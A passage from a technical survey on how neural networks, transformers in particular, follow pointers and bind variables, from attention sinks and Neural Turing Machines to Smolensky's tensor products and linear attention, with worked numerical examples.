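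Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can give some items a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a family of such functions, called α-entmax, and shows that an item gets all the weight if its score exceeds every other score by a margin that does not depend on the number of items. With α set to 2, that margin is 1. Inexact retrieval therefore comes from softmax, not from matching queries with keys.

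Even when softmax mixes small amounts of other values into the result, a later step can remove the error. In the worked example, the head returned (9.5, 0.6). If the network uses only the codes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), a feed-forward layer can round this to exactly (10, 0). Rounding fails when the mixture is too far from the right code, or when the network has no fixed set of codes to round to.

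### Copying, sharing and overwriting

A C program can copy a pointer like any other number. If cells 2000 and 3000 both contain 1000, they point to the same cell, and a program that changes cell 1000 through one pointer will read the new value through the other.

A query can't be copied directly, because it is used only inside the head that computes it. But the head computes it from information in the residual stream, and attention can carry that information to a later position, where a head can compute a matching query from it. In this sense a transformer can store pointers and pass them as data. The copied information passes through a value matrix and an output matrix, so some of it may be lost, which doesn't happen when a C pointer is copied.

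Sharing works well from one layer to the next. Any number of heads and positions can match the same key. If a low layer adds new information to the residual stream at "jam", every higher-layer head that matches "jam" can retrieve it. The queries don't need to be updated, just as `ptr` doesn't need to be updated when `i` changes.

The comparison with a pointer fails for changes that come later in the text. Because of the causal mask, the residual stream at "jam" is fixed once the model has processed that word. During generation, the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and *Attention as Binding* describes how each step appends new pairs to the cache. If the text continues with "Pete now loves pie", the old entry at "jam" remains and the model adds new ones. Attention can retrieve the current value if its queries favour the newest entry, which makes reassigned variables a harder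 test than ordinary retrieval.

Other designs have true overwriting. The Neural Turing Machine, the system that Graves and colleagues introduced, has a separate memory that it can both read and write. Each write first erases and then adds:

new content = old content × (1 − w × e) + w × a

Here w is the weight on the cell, e sets how much to erase and a is the new content. If a cell contains 10 and the network writes 4 with w = 1 and e = 1, the cell then contains 4. If w is only 0.9, the result is 10 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so an imprecise address leaves part of the old content behind. A transformer layer can do something similar at its own position by adding a vector that cancels an earlier one. Linear attention, which merges all its keys and values into one matrix, can subtract an old value from that matrix.

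### A pointer to nothing

In C, a pointer with no target can be set to null, and a program can check for null before following the pointer. Softmax attention has no equivalent, because its weights always add up to one. If 1,000 keys all have a score of −50, each gets a weight of 0.001, just as it would if every score were +50. The head then returns the average of all 1,000 values, even though no key matched the query.

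A head can get around this if one position has a value close to zero. When nothing else matches, the head gives nearly all its weight to that position, so the output is also close to zero. Trained models often use the first token of the input this way, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, goes to the marker that opens the text. Earlier work on other models called the pattern "null attention" and "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.

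One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Barbero and colleagues found that the value vectors were longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the opening marker. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and hardly changes it otherwise, which they compare to an if-else statement.

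The first token suits this role because the mask makes it always available and keeps it from varying with the rest of the text. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later position can attend to the first token, which never receives information from any other.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for some tasks softmax attention must form a sink, meaning it puts most of its weight on a token that carries no content. In the task, a network must output the average of the preceding tokens when it meets a trigger, and zero everywhere else. If it gave noticeable weight to ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, their values would have to be near zero to keep the output at zero. But the network needs those same values to compute the average at the trigger, so the weight has to go to the first token,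 which carries no content. In a single-layer model, the weight on that token must approach one at every position without a trigger as the error approaches zero. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without a sink, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one.

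Sinks may also stop deep models from mixing the information at different positions too much, as Barbero and colleagues argue. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread more widely through the network if they had removed the opening marker. This fits well with the idea of a null pointer, since a head that retrieves almost nothing also passes on almost nothing. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that gated attention can also switch off a head, by turning down its output directly.

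A null of this kind requires larger scores. Suppose the first token has a value of zero and 999 other keys have a score of 0 when they don't match. The first token needs a score of 11.5 to get 99% of the weight. A real target then needs a score about 4.6 higher, or 16.1, to get 99% itself. If a partial match has a score in between, the head returns a fraction of its value, which has no equivalent in C. The head can also fail to return null when the target is missing, if another key is similar enough to the target to get a high score. An experiment described later creates this case on purpose.

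### Networks with explicit pointers

Some networks have pointers built into their design. The Neural Turing Machine, which came three years before the transformer, has a controller network and, in most of the experiments, a memory of 128 rows. Each read is a weighted sum of the rows. The controller can set the weights by content, much as attention does, or it can shift the previous step's weights to the next row, which resembles adding one to a pointer. A shift that is only 80% certain spreads some weight to the neighbouring rows, so the design includes a step that sharpens the weights again.

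Graves and colleagues trained the Neural Turing Machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random vectors, then gave it a sequence of 120. It copied most of this correctly but repeated one vector, so all the following ones appeared one place late. In another task, the network saw a list of items, then one item again, and had to produce the next item on the list. Graves and colleagues inspected the memory and found that the network stored a compressed version of each item, looked up the matching version by content and then moved one row further. The network learned this procedure through training, but they had built in the shift operation, which they found essential for some forms of generalisation.

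Later versions of the Neural Turing Machine separated addresses from contents more clearly. In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes*, Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues (2016) gave each memory cell an address vector and a content vector, much like the division between keys and values in attention. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) still combines search by content with movement by location, as the original did.

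*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) describes a network that uses attention weights to choose a position in the input instead of summing the contents. One task was to find the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex polygon that encloses them all, by listing the points at its corners. A network that predicted coordinates could give a location slightly off the real point, but a pointer network always selects one of the actual points, though it may be the wrong one. Its choices got worse as the input grew. After training on sets of 5 to 50 points, it found the exact polygon 69.6% of the time for 50 points, 50.3% for 100 and 1.3% for 500. Even at 500 points, its polygons covered 99.2% of the correct area, so most of its errors were small.

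Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory, or PANM, stores a real address for each item in the input, a binary number such as 0010 or 0011. A separate network, the Pointer Unit, starts from one address and computes the next, without access to the data at either. Another part of the system then retrieves the item. To copy a list, the Pointer Unit only has to learn to add one, which works whatever the items are. Le and colleagues start the numbering at a random address for each training example, so that training covers the whole range of addresses even if all the training lists are short.

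The separation helped. *Enhancing Length Extrapolation in Sequential Models with Pointer-Augmented Neural Memory* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, trained the network on lists of about ten items and tested it on lists up to eight times as long. The network copied 74.8% correctly on average, against 60.2% for the best of the other networks at each length. In the published version, PANM raised the average score of Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, from 14.7 to 62.7 on a set of algorithmic tasks, where scores run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct output. PANM still makes copying errors that a correct C program would not. Its pointer is a weighted mixture of addresses, so it can end up between two of them.

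With weights set by hand, this source of error almost disappears. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, describes a transformer that runs programs compiled from a subset of C. It has eight layers, and each pass through them carries out one instruction. The memory, the program and the number of the current instruction are all columns of one large matrix, which goes back into the first layer after each pass. One of its 22 instructions, LOAD, does what `*ptr` does in C:

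1. A head reads the cell that the instruction names and finds a number there, such as 7.
2. A feed-forward layer turns this number into the position code of memory cell 7.
3. A head in the next layer uses that code as a query, matches it with the position codes of all columns and copies the contents of cell 7.

The position codes explain why the match is so clean. In the standard version there are 1,024 columns, and each has a code of ten entries that are either +1 or −1. The dot product of a code with itself is 10, and with a code that differs in one entry it is 8. With ordinary softmax, a lead of 2 would give the target only about 28% of the weight against all the other codes. Loom multiplies the scores by 10, which raises the lead to 20 and leaves less than one part in ten million of the weight for all the other codes together. The querying column also matches itself and takes half the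 weight, so the network scales the result to compensate. A final layer rounds the stored values back to +1 or −1, so small errors don't build up from one instruction to the next.

An instruction called STORE writes to the cell that a pointer names. Attention can only bring information to a position from elsewhere, so the target cell has to fetch the new value. A feed-forward layer puts the target's position code into the address field of the work area, and the memory column with that code then matches the field and copies the value. A causal mask, like that of a language model, would allow this write because the work area occupies the first columns. But it would block reads, which bring instructions and data to the work area from later columns, so Loom has no mask. STORE shortens a program that solves Sudoku puzzles from 1,085 instructions to 284, because the program no longer has to list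 every cell it might write to.

Loom also has an instruction, FIND, that searches by content and returns the address of the cell containing a given value. If two cells contain the value, FIND returns an average of their addresses, which is the address of neither. LOAD doesn't have this problem, since no two columns have the same position code. An out-of-range pointer leads to an unintended column, much as a bad pointer in C can lead to unrelated data.

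Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, so attention and feed-forward layers can follow pointers reliably, read through them and write through them. The transformer's basic operations therefore don't rule out pointers. The result is much weaker evidence about trained models, because Turkcan calculated every weight, and 99.9% of them are zero. Loom also depends on sharpened scores, repeated passes and the absence of a mask, features that most language models don't share. The Neural Turing Machine and PANM did learn from examples, but their designers had built in a supply of numbered addresses or a way to shift an address. An ordinary language model starts training with neither, and Loom's success doesn't show how likely gradient descent is to find a similar arrangement.

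## What counts as binding a variable

Turkcan calculated every weight in Loom, and so knew that it follows pointers. With a trained model, we have to infer whether it does from its answers and internal vectors. If a model answers "Pete" to "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves jam?", it may have linked Pete to jam, or it may just tend to pick the last name in the text. A useful definition of variable binding has to distinguish these cases.

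Binding a variable means temporarily linking it to an arbitrary value so that the same operation works whatever the value is. In the jam text, the variable is "the person who loves jam" and its value is Pete. An association is a weaker connection, in which one item tends to activate another because the two have occurred together. "Ann", "pie", "Pete" and "jam" all occur together in the text, so association could lead from "jam" to Ann as well as to Pete.

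The difference matters most in reasoning. *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture* (Holyoak and Hummel, 2000) gives a rule with three variables: if X loves Y and Y loves Z, then X is jealous of Z. Suppose John loves Mary and Mary loves George. A system could guess from the resemblance between these facts and the rule that somebody is jealous, but not who is jealous of whom. To conclude that John is jealous of George, it has to assign John to X and George to Z, and keep both assignments while it applies the rule.

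### The binding problem

Neural networks have trouble with such assignments because different items share the same units. The chapter *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003, first published 2001) gives an example in which four units encode four items: a is 1010, b is 1100, c is 0011 and d is 0101. All four units are active when a and d are both present, and also when b and c are both present, so the pattern doesn't show which pair is present. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

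If every feature has its own unit, the active units don't show which features belong to the same object. A red square next to a blue circle activates the units for red, square, blue and circle, and so does a blue square next to a red circle.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, define the binding problem as the inability of networks to combine, flexibly and as needed, information that is spread across many units. They argue that this is much of the reason networks generalise to new situations less well than people do. They divide the problem into three tasks, which are forming separate entities from raw input (segregation), keeping the information about each entity apart (representation), and using the entities to build new inferences (composition). Segregation is easier in text than in vision because text already comes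 in tokens. A model reading text still has to do the other two tasks, since it must keep Ann's pie apart from Pete's jam and then use the right link between person and food.

One proposed solution, binding by synchrony, uses the timing of activity. In "Sam sold a book", the units for "Sam" and "seller" fire together at one phase of a cycle, while the units for "book" and "thing sold" fire together at another. This requires no weight changes, but Marcus notes that the number of distinct phases is usually estimated at fewer than ten, which limits the network to a few bindings at a time.

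### Five criteria

Five criteria turn the definition into something an experimenter can test.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test on the jam text |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary pairing | Any value can go with any variable | Swap the foods, so that the answer should be "Ann" |
| Made on the spot | The link comes from the current input, with the weights fixed | Use invented people whom training cannot have linked to any food |
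| Coexistence | Several links hold at once without confusion | Ask about pie as well as jam, then add more people |
| Same operation | The lookup works whatever the value is | Use names that the model can read and repeat but has never met in such a sentence |
| Rebinding | The variable can take a new value | Add "Now only Ann loves jam" and ask again |

A model can pass some of these tests by a shortcut that the experimenter hasn't thought of. Interchange interventions can test whether the model's answer depends on the supposed link.

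Two of the criteria have practical limits, because any finite system can hold only so many links at once and represent only so many values. Marcus (1998) points out in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* that a program that can represent numbers only up to 2⁶⁴ cannot copy 2⁶⁴ + 1. Nobody concludes from this that the program lacks variables. A failure counts against binding only if the system can represent the value but cannot use it in the lookup.

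Marcus sets a higher standard in *Relations between Variables*, because he asks what a system needs to compute with variables. Besides bindings, he requires a way to represent relations between variables, such as y = x + 2, and a way to learn them from examples. He treats synchrony as a way to represent bindings, and says a system needs other machinery to use them. With bindings alone, a system could record that x is 7 but be unable to add 2 to it.

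### Four hard cases

The criteria give mixed verdicts on four mechanisms that can look like binding.

| Mechanism | Arbitrary pairing | Made on the spot | Coexistence | Same operation | Rebinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learned fact that Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only by retraining |
| A unit that fires only for red squares | Only if the pair has a unit | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the new pair has a unit |
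| A lookup that works only for familiar names | Among familiar names | Yes | Yes | No | Among familiar names |
| A rule that always picks the second person | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Training could have linked Paris to any country, and a model can store thousands of such facts at once. But the link is in the weights, and nothing in the current text created it. Marcus makes a similar point about a table in which 1 stands for Adam, 2 for Eve, 3 for Cain and 4 for Abel. The table gives no way to work out what 5 stands for, so looking up a number in it isn't an operation over a variable.

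Marcus borrows an example from Jackendoff and Mataric to contrast habit with binding. A man who usually parks in lot L parks in lot E one morning. That evening he may walk to lot L if he is inattentive, but if he stops to think, he remembers lot E after parking there once. Similarly, a model may have learned that Paris is in France. If a text begins "In this novel, Paris is in Italy" and the model then answers "Italy" when asked where Paris is in the novel, it has used a binding it formed from that text.

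The red-square unit is an example of conjunctive coding, in which each combination has a unit of its own. It prevents the confusion with blue squares and red circles, and Marcus accepts it as a way of binding temporarily. He thinks the brain uses it to some extent, since some neurons respond most strongly when a particular object appears in a particular place. But conjunctive coding requires many units. With 4 variables and 128 possible values, a network needs 4 × 128 = 512 units, and a new value has no unit. Each unit also has its own connections, so what the network learns about red squares doesn't automatically apply to red triangles.

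A lookup restricted to familiar values is easy to mistake for binding if the network is tested only on examples it was trained on. Holyoak and Hummel describe a network that St. John trained on a million short texts, such as "John decided to go to a restaurant; John drove a jeep to the restaurant". When St. John gave it the new statement that George had decided to go to the airport, the network typically predicted that he would drive to the restaurant or the beach. It had learned which destinations occur in such stories, but not that people drive to the place they have decided to go to.

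The rule that always picks the second person has the opposite weakness. It works for any name, including one that nobody has used before, and it gives the right answer to "Who loves jam?" in the original text. But it also answers "Pete" to "Who loves pie?", because it ignores the foods. In a sense the rule does involve a variable, "the second person", but it doesn't bind "the person who loves jam", so any claim about binding has to specify the variable. If a model instead works out that jam is the second food and then fetches the second person, its answer depends on the pairing, and it could meet all five criteria.

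### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned these issues into a challenge to neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, begin with the way people know a language. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and their argument runs as follows:

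1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".
2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought that it expresses, so anyone who can have one of these thoughts can have the other.
3. Having a thought means being in a state that represents something, as connectionists agree.
4. The best explanation of why the two abilities go together is that the two representations consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
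5. Representations in a connectionist network don't have parts in this sense, because the only basic relation between its nodes is that one affects the activity of another.
6. Therefore the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

To support the fifth step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer C from "C and D". The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The first node's label contains an "A", but the node itself has no such part, and the network needs another connection to infer C from "C and D". Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that the links in such networks "are not generalized pointers", since a link can only mean something like "sends activation to".

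They also consider a possible repair, in which each node stands for a person in a role. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produces the same set. More specific features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would separate the two, but the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences. The example illustrates the coexistence criterion, because each sentence is easy to represent alone but two are hard to represent together.

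The fourth step is an inference to the best explanation, so a rival account of systematicity could undermine it. The fifth describes networks whose links are the same for every input, so it doesn't transfer directly to transformers, which have fixed matrices but compute new attention weights for every text. What "Pete" contributes to another position can therefore depend on what the text says about him.

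Connectionists objected to the fifth step early on. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that there had been many attempts to represent structure in neural networks, so structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that a network could implement a classical symbol system. Whether such a network would "merely implement" symbols is a separate dispute.

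A later reply, *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013), describes a trained network that interprets sentences such as "the blue pyramid is on the green block". It first receives a scene of two to four objects, one feature at a time, and then the sentence as a string of speech sounds. It generalised to scenes and sentences that were not in its training data, and an analysis suggested that it had learned to combine patterns of activity as if they were symbols. However, the designers had labelled every feature with its object, as in "large, L2" and "red, L2", so the network had to remember and use these links but did not have to work out which features belonged together.

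### A production system made of neuron-like units

Three years before Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, Touretzky and Hinton gave the most concrete early answer in *Symbols Among the Neurons* (1985). They built a production system out of simple units that are either on or off. A production system is a program that repeatedly finds a rule matching the contents of its memory and carries it out.

The memory stores triples of symbols from an alphabet of 25, so there are 25³ = 15,625 possible triples. Giving each triple its own unit would be wasteful, so Touretzky and Hinton used 2,000 units. Each unit responds to six symbols in each of the three places, or 6³ = 216 triples. Any one triple therefore activates about 2,000 × 216 / 15,625 ≈ 28 units. BoltzCONS, the list-processing network described earlier, has a memory of the same size.

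Their second version has rules with a variable. One rule looks for the triples (x A B) and (x C D), where x can be any symbol but has to be the same in both. Suppose the memory contains (F A B), (F C D) and (G O K). The network finds the match like this:

1. The memory units excite matching units in two separate groups, and inhibition within each group leaves only enough activity for one triple.
2. Units for the rule favour triples that end in A B in one group and in C D in the other.
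3. A further set of units, the Bind cells, represents the value of x, with 40 cells for each of the 25 symbols. The cells for F receive input from units in both groups that accept F in the first place, and they excite those units in return.
4. The sets of Bind cells compete, and the network settles with (F A B) in one group, (F C D) in the other and the cells for F active.
5. Connections back to the memory open, and the rule adds or deletes triples, with F wherever its right-hand side contains x.

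If the memory contained (F A B) and (G C D) instead, no symbol would fit both triples and the rule should not apply.

The network meets most of the criteria in this small domain. Any of the 25 symbols can be the value of x, the network binds x without changing its weights, the same rule applies to each symbol, and x can have a different value in the next cycle. Coexistence is the weak point because the rules allow only one variable, always in the first place of a triple, and Touretzky and Hinton assumed that only one rule with one binding would be applicable at a time. When several rules partly matched the memory, their combined influence could make the network settle on the wrong one.

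Both versions ran successfully with about six rules and two to six triples in memory. In one test, the system fired rules more than a thousand times overnight with no sign that its memory was deteriorating. This refutes the claim that networks of simple units cannot bind variables. But Touretzky and Hinton chose the weights and wired in the rules, so it was still unknown whether a network could learn to do the same.

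### Marcus and the identity function

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made learning the centre of his argument. His main example is the identity function, f(x) = x, which simply copies its input. Suppose you see these pairs of binary numbers:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People whom Marcus asked informally answered 1111. But every number in the examples ends in 0, so 1110 would fit the evidence equally well.

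Marcus trained a network with 10 input units, 10 hidden units and 10 output units on this task. After training on all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, it copied them correctly. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, it failed on odd numbers. Given 1111111111, for instance, it produced 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference.

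The explanation lies in backpropagation, the standard method of training such networks. For a connection from unit a to output unit j, the rule is

change in weight = learning rate × error at j × activation of a

The error at output unit j depends only on that unit's target and activation. During training on even numbers, the last input unit is always 0, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. The last output unit's target is also always 0, so it learns to stay off. Nothing the other nine output units learn about copying carries over to it.

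Marcus's argument has three premises. The first is that people extend functions such as identity to items with features that were absent from the examples. He calls this generalising outside the training space, and he supports the premise partly with experiments on infants. The second is that a network cannot do this if it spreads a variable over many units and trains each connection separately. The third is that any adequate model of the mind has to do what people do. He concludes that the mind needs operations defined over variables, which copy whatever value they are given.

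More experience helps only if it is of the right kind. Marcus trained the same network to copy both odd and even numbers, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers, though it had learned to copy them. In another experiment, a network that predicted the next word of a sentence learned "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", but didn't complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket".

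The conclusion doesn't cover all networks. If a single unit represents the whole number and a single weight w connects it to the output, then output = w × input. One example, 2 → 2, is enough to set w to 1, and the network then copies 7 or 3,252 without having seen either. Marcus accepts this, but such a network can learn very little else. He says the limitation applies to networks that train each weight independently. If all ten digits shared one weight, training on the first nine would also train the tenth. A transformer shares its matrices across positions, so what it learns at one position applies at others, though a token that never occurred in training would still have an untrained vector. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) reports that whether a learning algorithm extends identity to new letters depends on how its inputs are encoded and how it is trained.

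The best early reply came from Jeff Elman, who had designed the type of network that failed on "blicket". His *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998) distinguishes new combinations of familiar features from new features. He finds failure on new features unsurprising. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, don't develop neurons that respond to them. To test new combinations, he trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. After 10,000 training steps, the network still predicted "boy" as a possible word after "the girl talks to", because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as other words for people.

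Elman's result shows generalisation, but not binding. The network only had to place "boy" in the class of words for people, any of which could come next, whereas completing "a blicket is a" requires retrieving one particular word. Marcus also found that such generalisations can be fragile. His network at first predicted both "Susan" and "Mary" after the new phrase "John blickets", but further training on "John blickets Susan" made "Mary" less likely.

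### Gallistel and King on readable and writable memory

In *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), the psychologist C. R. Gallistel and the cognitive scientist Adam Philip King base a different argument on behaviour that requires animals to combine remembered quantities acquired at different times. A desert ant takes a winding route while searching for food but runs home in a nearly straight line, which requires a running total of its movements. At each step, its nervous system has to combine the stored position with the latest movement.

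An animal could not store every answer in advance, because there are too many possible combinations. With 10,000 distinguishable positions and 1,000 possible movements, the table would need 10 million entries. A compact procedure such as addition avoids the table, but it needs both numbers at the same place and time. The older number therefore has to be stored in a form that later computation can find and use. Gallistel and King conclude that brains must have an addressable read-write memory, in which the address serves as the variable and the stored content as its value. They doubt that changes in the strength of synapses, the usual candidate for memory in the brain, could provide such a memory.

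Connectionists already had part of an answer. Marcus, who also thinks the mind needs registers, describes a unit that feeds its activity back into itself. With a suitable weight, an input of 1 switches it on, an input of 0 switches it off, and an input of 0.5 leaves it as it was. The unit stores one bit without any change in its connections, and a bank of such units can store a number. But such a bank alone doesn't explain how a procedure finds the right number among many. The Neural Turing Machine later showed that a network can learn to use an addressable memory.

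Gallistel and King's argument does not fully support their conclusion. The ant needs its stored position to last and be available at its next movement, but numbered cells are only one way to achieve this. Retrieval by content would also work if the key for "current position" stayed the same when the position changed. A transformer's cache of keys and values can meet this condition within a single text, as long as the query selects the latest entry.

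## Binding vectors by multiplication and by shared position

A memory has to keep each value attached to its own key, or a lookup for "jam" could return Ann as easily as Pete. A network can attach two vectors by multiplying them, which creates a new pattern that depends on both, or by storing them unchanged at the same position. Attention normally uses a shared position, but without the softmax it is mathematically the same as a multiplication scheme from 1990.

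### Smolensky's tensor product

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that representations in a neural network have no parts. Smolensky (1990) replied in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by showing how to use vectors to build a structure that has parts. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", the roles can be "the one who loves pie" and "the one who loves jam", with Ann and Pete as their fillers.

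Simply adding the vectors for all the roles and fillers would lose the pairing, because the text with the foods swapped gives the same total. Smolensky therefore multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The outer product of two vectors is a grid that contains every entry of the first times every entry of the second. "Tensor product" is the more general term, which also covers products of three or more vectors. With fillers f₁ and f₂ and roles r₁ and r₂, the whole structure is

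M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ

Let Ann be (4, 1) and Pete (2, 5). Let the pie role be (1, 0) and the jam role (0, 1). The two grids and their sum are:

```
Ann and pie     Pete and jam     sum
  4  0             0  2          4  2
  1  0             0  5          1  5
```

To find out who loves jam, we multiply the sum by the jam role. The first row gives 4 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. The result is (2, 5), which is Pete's vector. Multiplying the same sum by the pie role gives (4, 1), which is Ann's.

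With these roles, each column holds one name, like a register in a computer. The roles can also span both columns, for example (0.6, 0.8) for pie and (0.8, −0.6) for jam. Every entry of the sum then depends on both names, but multiplying the sum by the jam role still returns exactly (2, 5). Retrieval is exact because the roles have length 1 and are orthogonal (their dot product is zero).

Now suppose the roles overlap. The pie role is (1, 0) again, but the jam role is (0.3, 0.954), which also has length 1 and has a dot product of 0.3 with the pie role. The sum becomes

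```
4.6  1.91
2.5  4.77
```

Multiplying it by the jam role gives about (3.2, 5.3), which is Pete plus 0.3 times Ann, or (2, 5) + 0.3 × (4, 1). The extra 0.3 of Ann is crosstalk. Smolensky proves that when all roles have the same length, the share of each wrong filler equals the cosine of the angle between its role and the right role.

The information about Pete is still intact. Smolensky also proves that retrieval can be exact whenever the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We read with a vector whose dot product is 1 with the jam role and 0 with the pie role, instead of with the jam role itself. Here that vector is (0, 1.048), and it returns (2, 5) again. But this vector depends on all the roles in use, so the system has to work it out in advance, whereas reading with the role itself requires only that role.

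### Capacity and the choice of roles

Vectors with N entries allow at most N orthogonal roles. Smolensky calculates that if a system instead chooses its roles at random, the expected overlap between two of them is about √(2 / (π(N − 1))), which is 0.10 for 64 entries and 0.035 for 512. By the same calculation, the expected crosstalk becomes as large as the correct filler at about 11 bindings for 64 entries and about 29 for 512. Smolensky considers this a very conservative estimate, because errors with opposite signs partly cancel. Unlike a bank of registers, which can hold only a fixed number of items, a tensor product can always take another binding, though each addition makes all the bindings a little noisier.

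Binding by multiplication preserves only the distinctions that the roles encode. Smolensky gives the example of storing the letter pairs "ab" and "cd" together. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the sum is the same as for "ad" and "cb". Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences about John loving Mary and Bill hating Sally cause the same confusion. If the role of "a" is instead "letter before b" and the role of "c" is "letter before d", the two sums differ. The designer or the learning process therefore has to find suitable roles first.

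The scheme includes several earlier ones as special cases. Smolensky shows that the memory in Touretzky and Hinton's production system is a tensor product with most of its units left out. The scheme also works in reverse, so multiplying M by Pete's vector from the other side returns the role he fills, which answers "What does Pete love?" If Pete fills two roles, the product is the sum of the two role vectors.

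The main drawback of tensor product binding is size. A filler vector and a role vector with 64 entries each give a grid of 4,096 numbers. If that grid then fills another 64-entry role in a larger structure, the product has 262,144 numbers.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, keep the size fixed. They use circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the grid along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. Two 64-entry vectors then give another 64-entry vector, which can itself fill a role in a larger structure, as Hinton wanted for his reduced descriptions. Because each number in the result is a sum of 64 products, the system gets back only a noisy version of a filler. It then compares this with a list of known vectors and takes the nearest.

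### The key-value associator and linear attention

Engineers used the same matrix as a memory long before Smolensky described it in terms of roles and fillers. *Key-value memory in the brain* traces it to a model that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972. The memory is a matrix M that starts at zero. For each key k and its value v, the system adds their outer product to M, and it reads the memory by multiplying M by a query. This is Smolensky's construction, with the roles called keys and the fillers called values.

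It is also attention without softmax. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give the derivation. Let K and V be matrices whose columns are the keys and values so far. Without softmax and scaling, the output for a query q is

V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = Mq

On the left, the head computes a score for each key and uses the scores to weight the values, as in ordinary attention. On the right, it multiplies the query by a single matrix. The two sides are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. Adding softmax would prevent this regrouping, because softmax must be applied to the scores Kᵀq before V multiplies them.

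Practical versions, known as linear attention, first apply a fixed function to the keys and queries, and usually divide the result by a normalising sum. They store only M and a running total for the normalisation, however long the text is. Schlag and colleagues connect them to systems from the early 1990s in which one network, with ordinary "slow" weights, continually changed the "fast" weights of another. The matrix M corresponds to the fast weights.

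Smolensky had already noticed that his construction is formally identical to Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. But he intended M mainly as a pattern of activity that represents a whole structure, so that a network could process the structure all at once, and only secondarily as a way to look up single fillers. Schlag and colleagues also point out that in Smolensky's construction the designer knows the structure in advance and assigns the roles, whereas a network with linear attention learns all its vectors.

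Linear attention inherits the limits of the tensor product. If keys have 64 entries, the memory cannot hold more than 64 pairs without some crosstalk. Rebinding also causes trouble, because adding a new pair does not remove the old one. In the example with orthogonal roles, suppose the text continues "Now Ann loves jam". If we add Ann's vector under the jam role, a query for jam returns (2, 5) + (4, 1) = (6, 6), which is neither Ann nor Pete. Schlag and colleagues therefore read the old value first and write only the difference:

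new M = M + β(v − v_old)kᵀ

The network computes β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. With β = 1, it adds the whole difference, (4, 1) − (2, 5) = (2, −4), to the old value, and the next query for jam returns exactly (4, 1).

### What softmax adds and what it costs

Softmax nearly eliminates the crosstalk from overlapping keys. Suppose the jam query again has a dot product of 1 with the jam key and 0.3 with the pie key, and the head multiplies these scores by 10. The scores become 10 and 3, so softmax gives Pete a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁷), or about 0.999.

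| How the system reads the memory when keys overlap by 0.3 | Result for "jam" |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the jam role (linear attention) | (3.2, 5.3) |
| Multiply by the exact unbinding vector | (2, 5) |
| Softmax with scores multiplied by 10 | (2.002, 4.996) |

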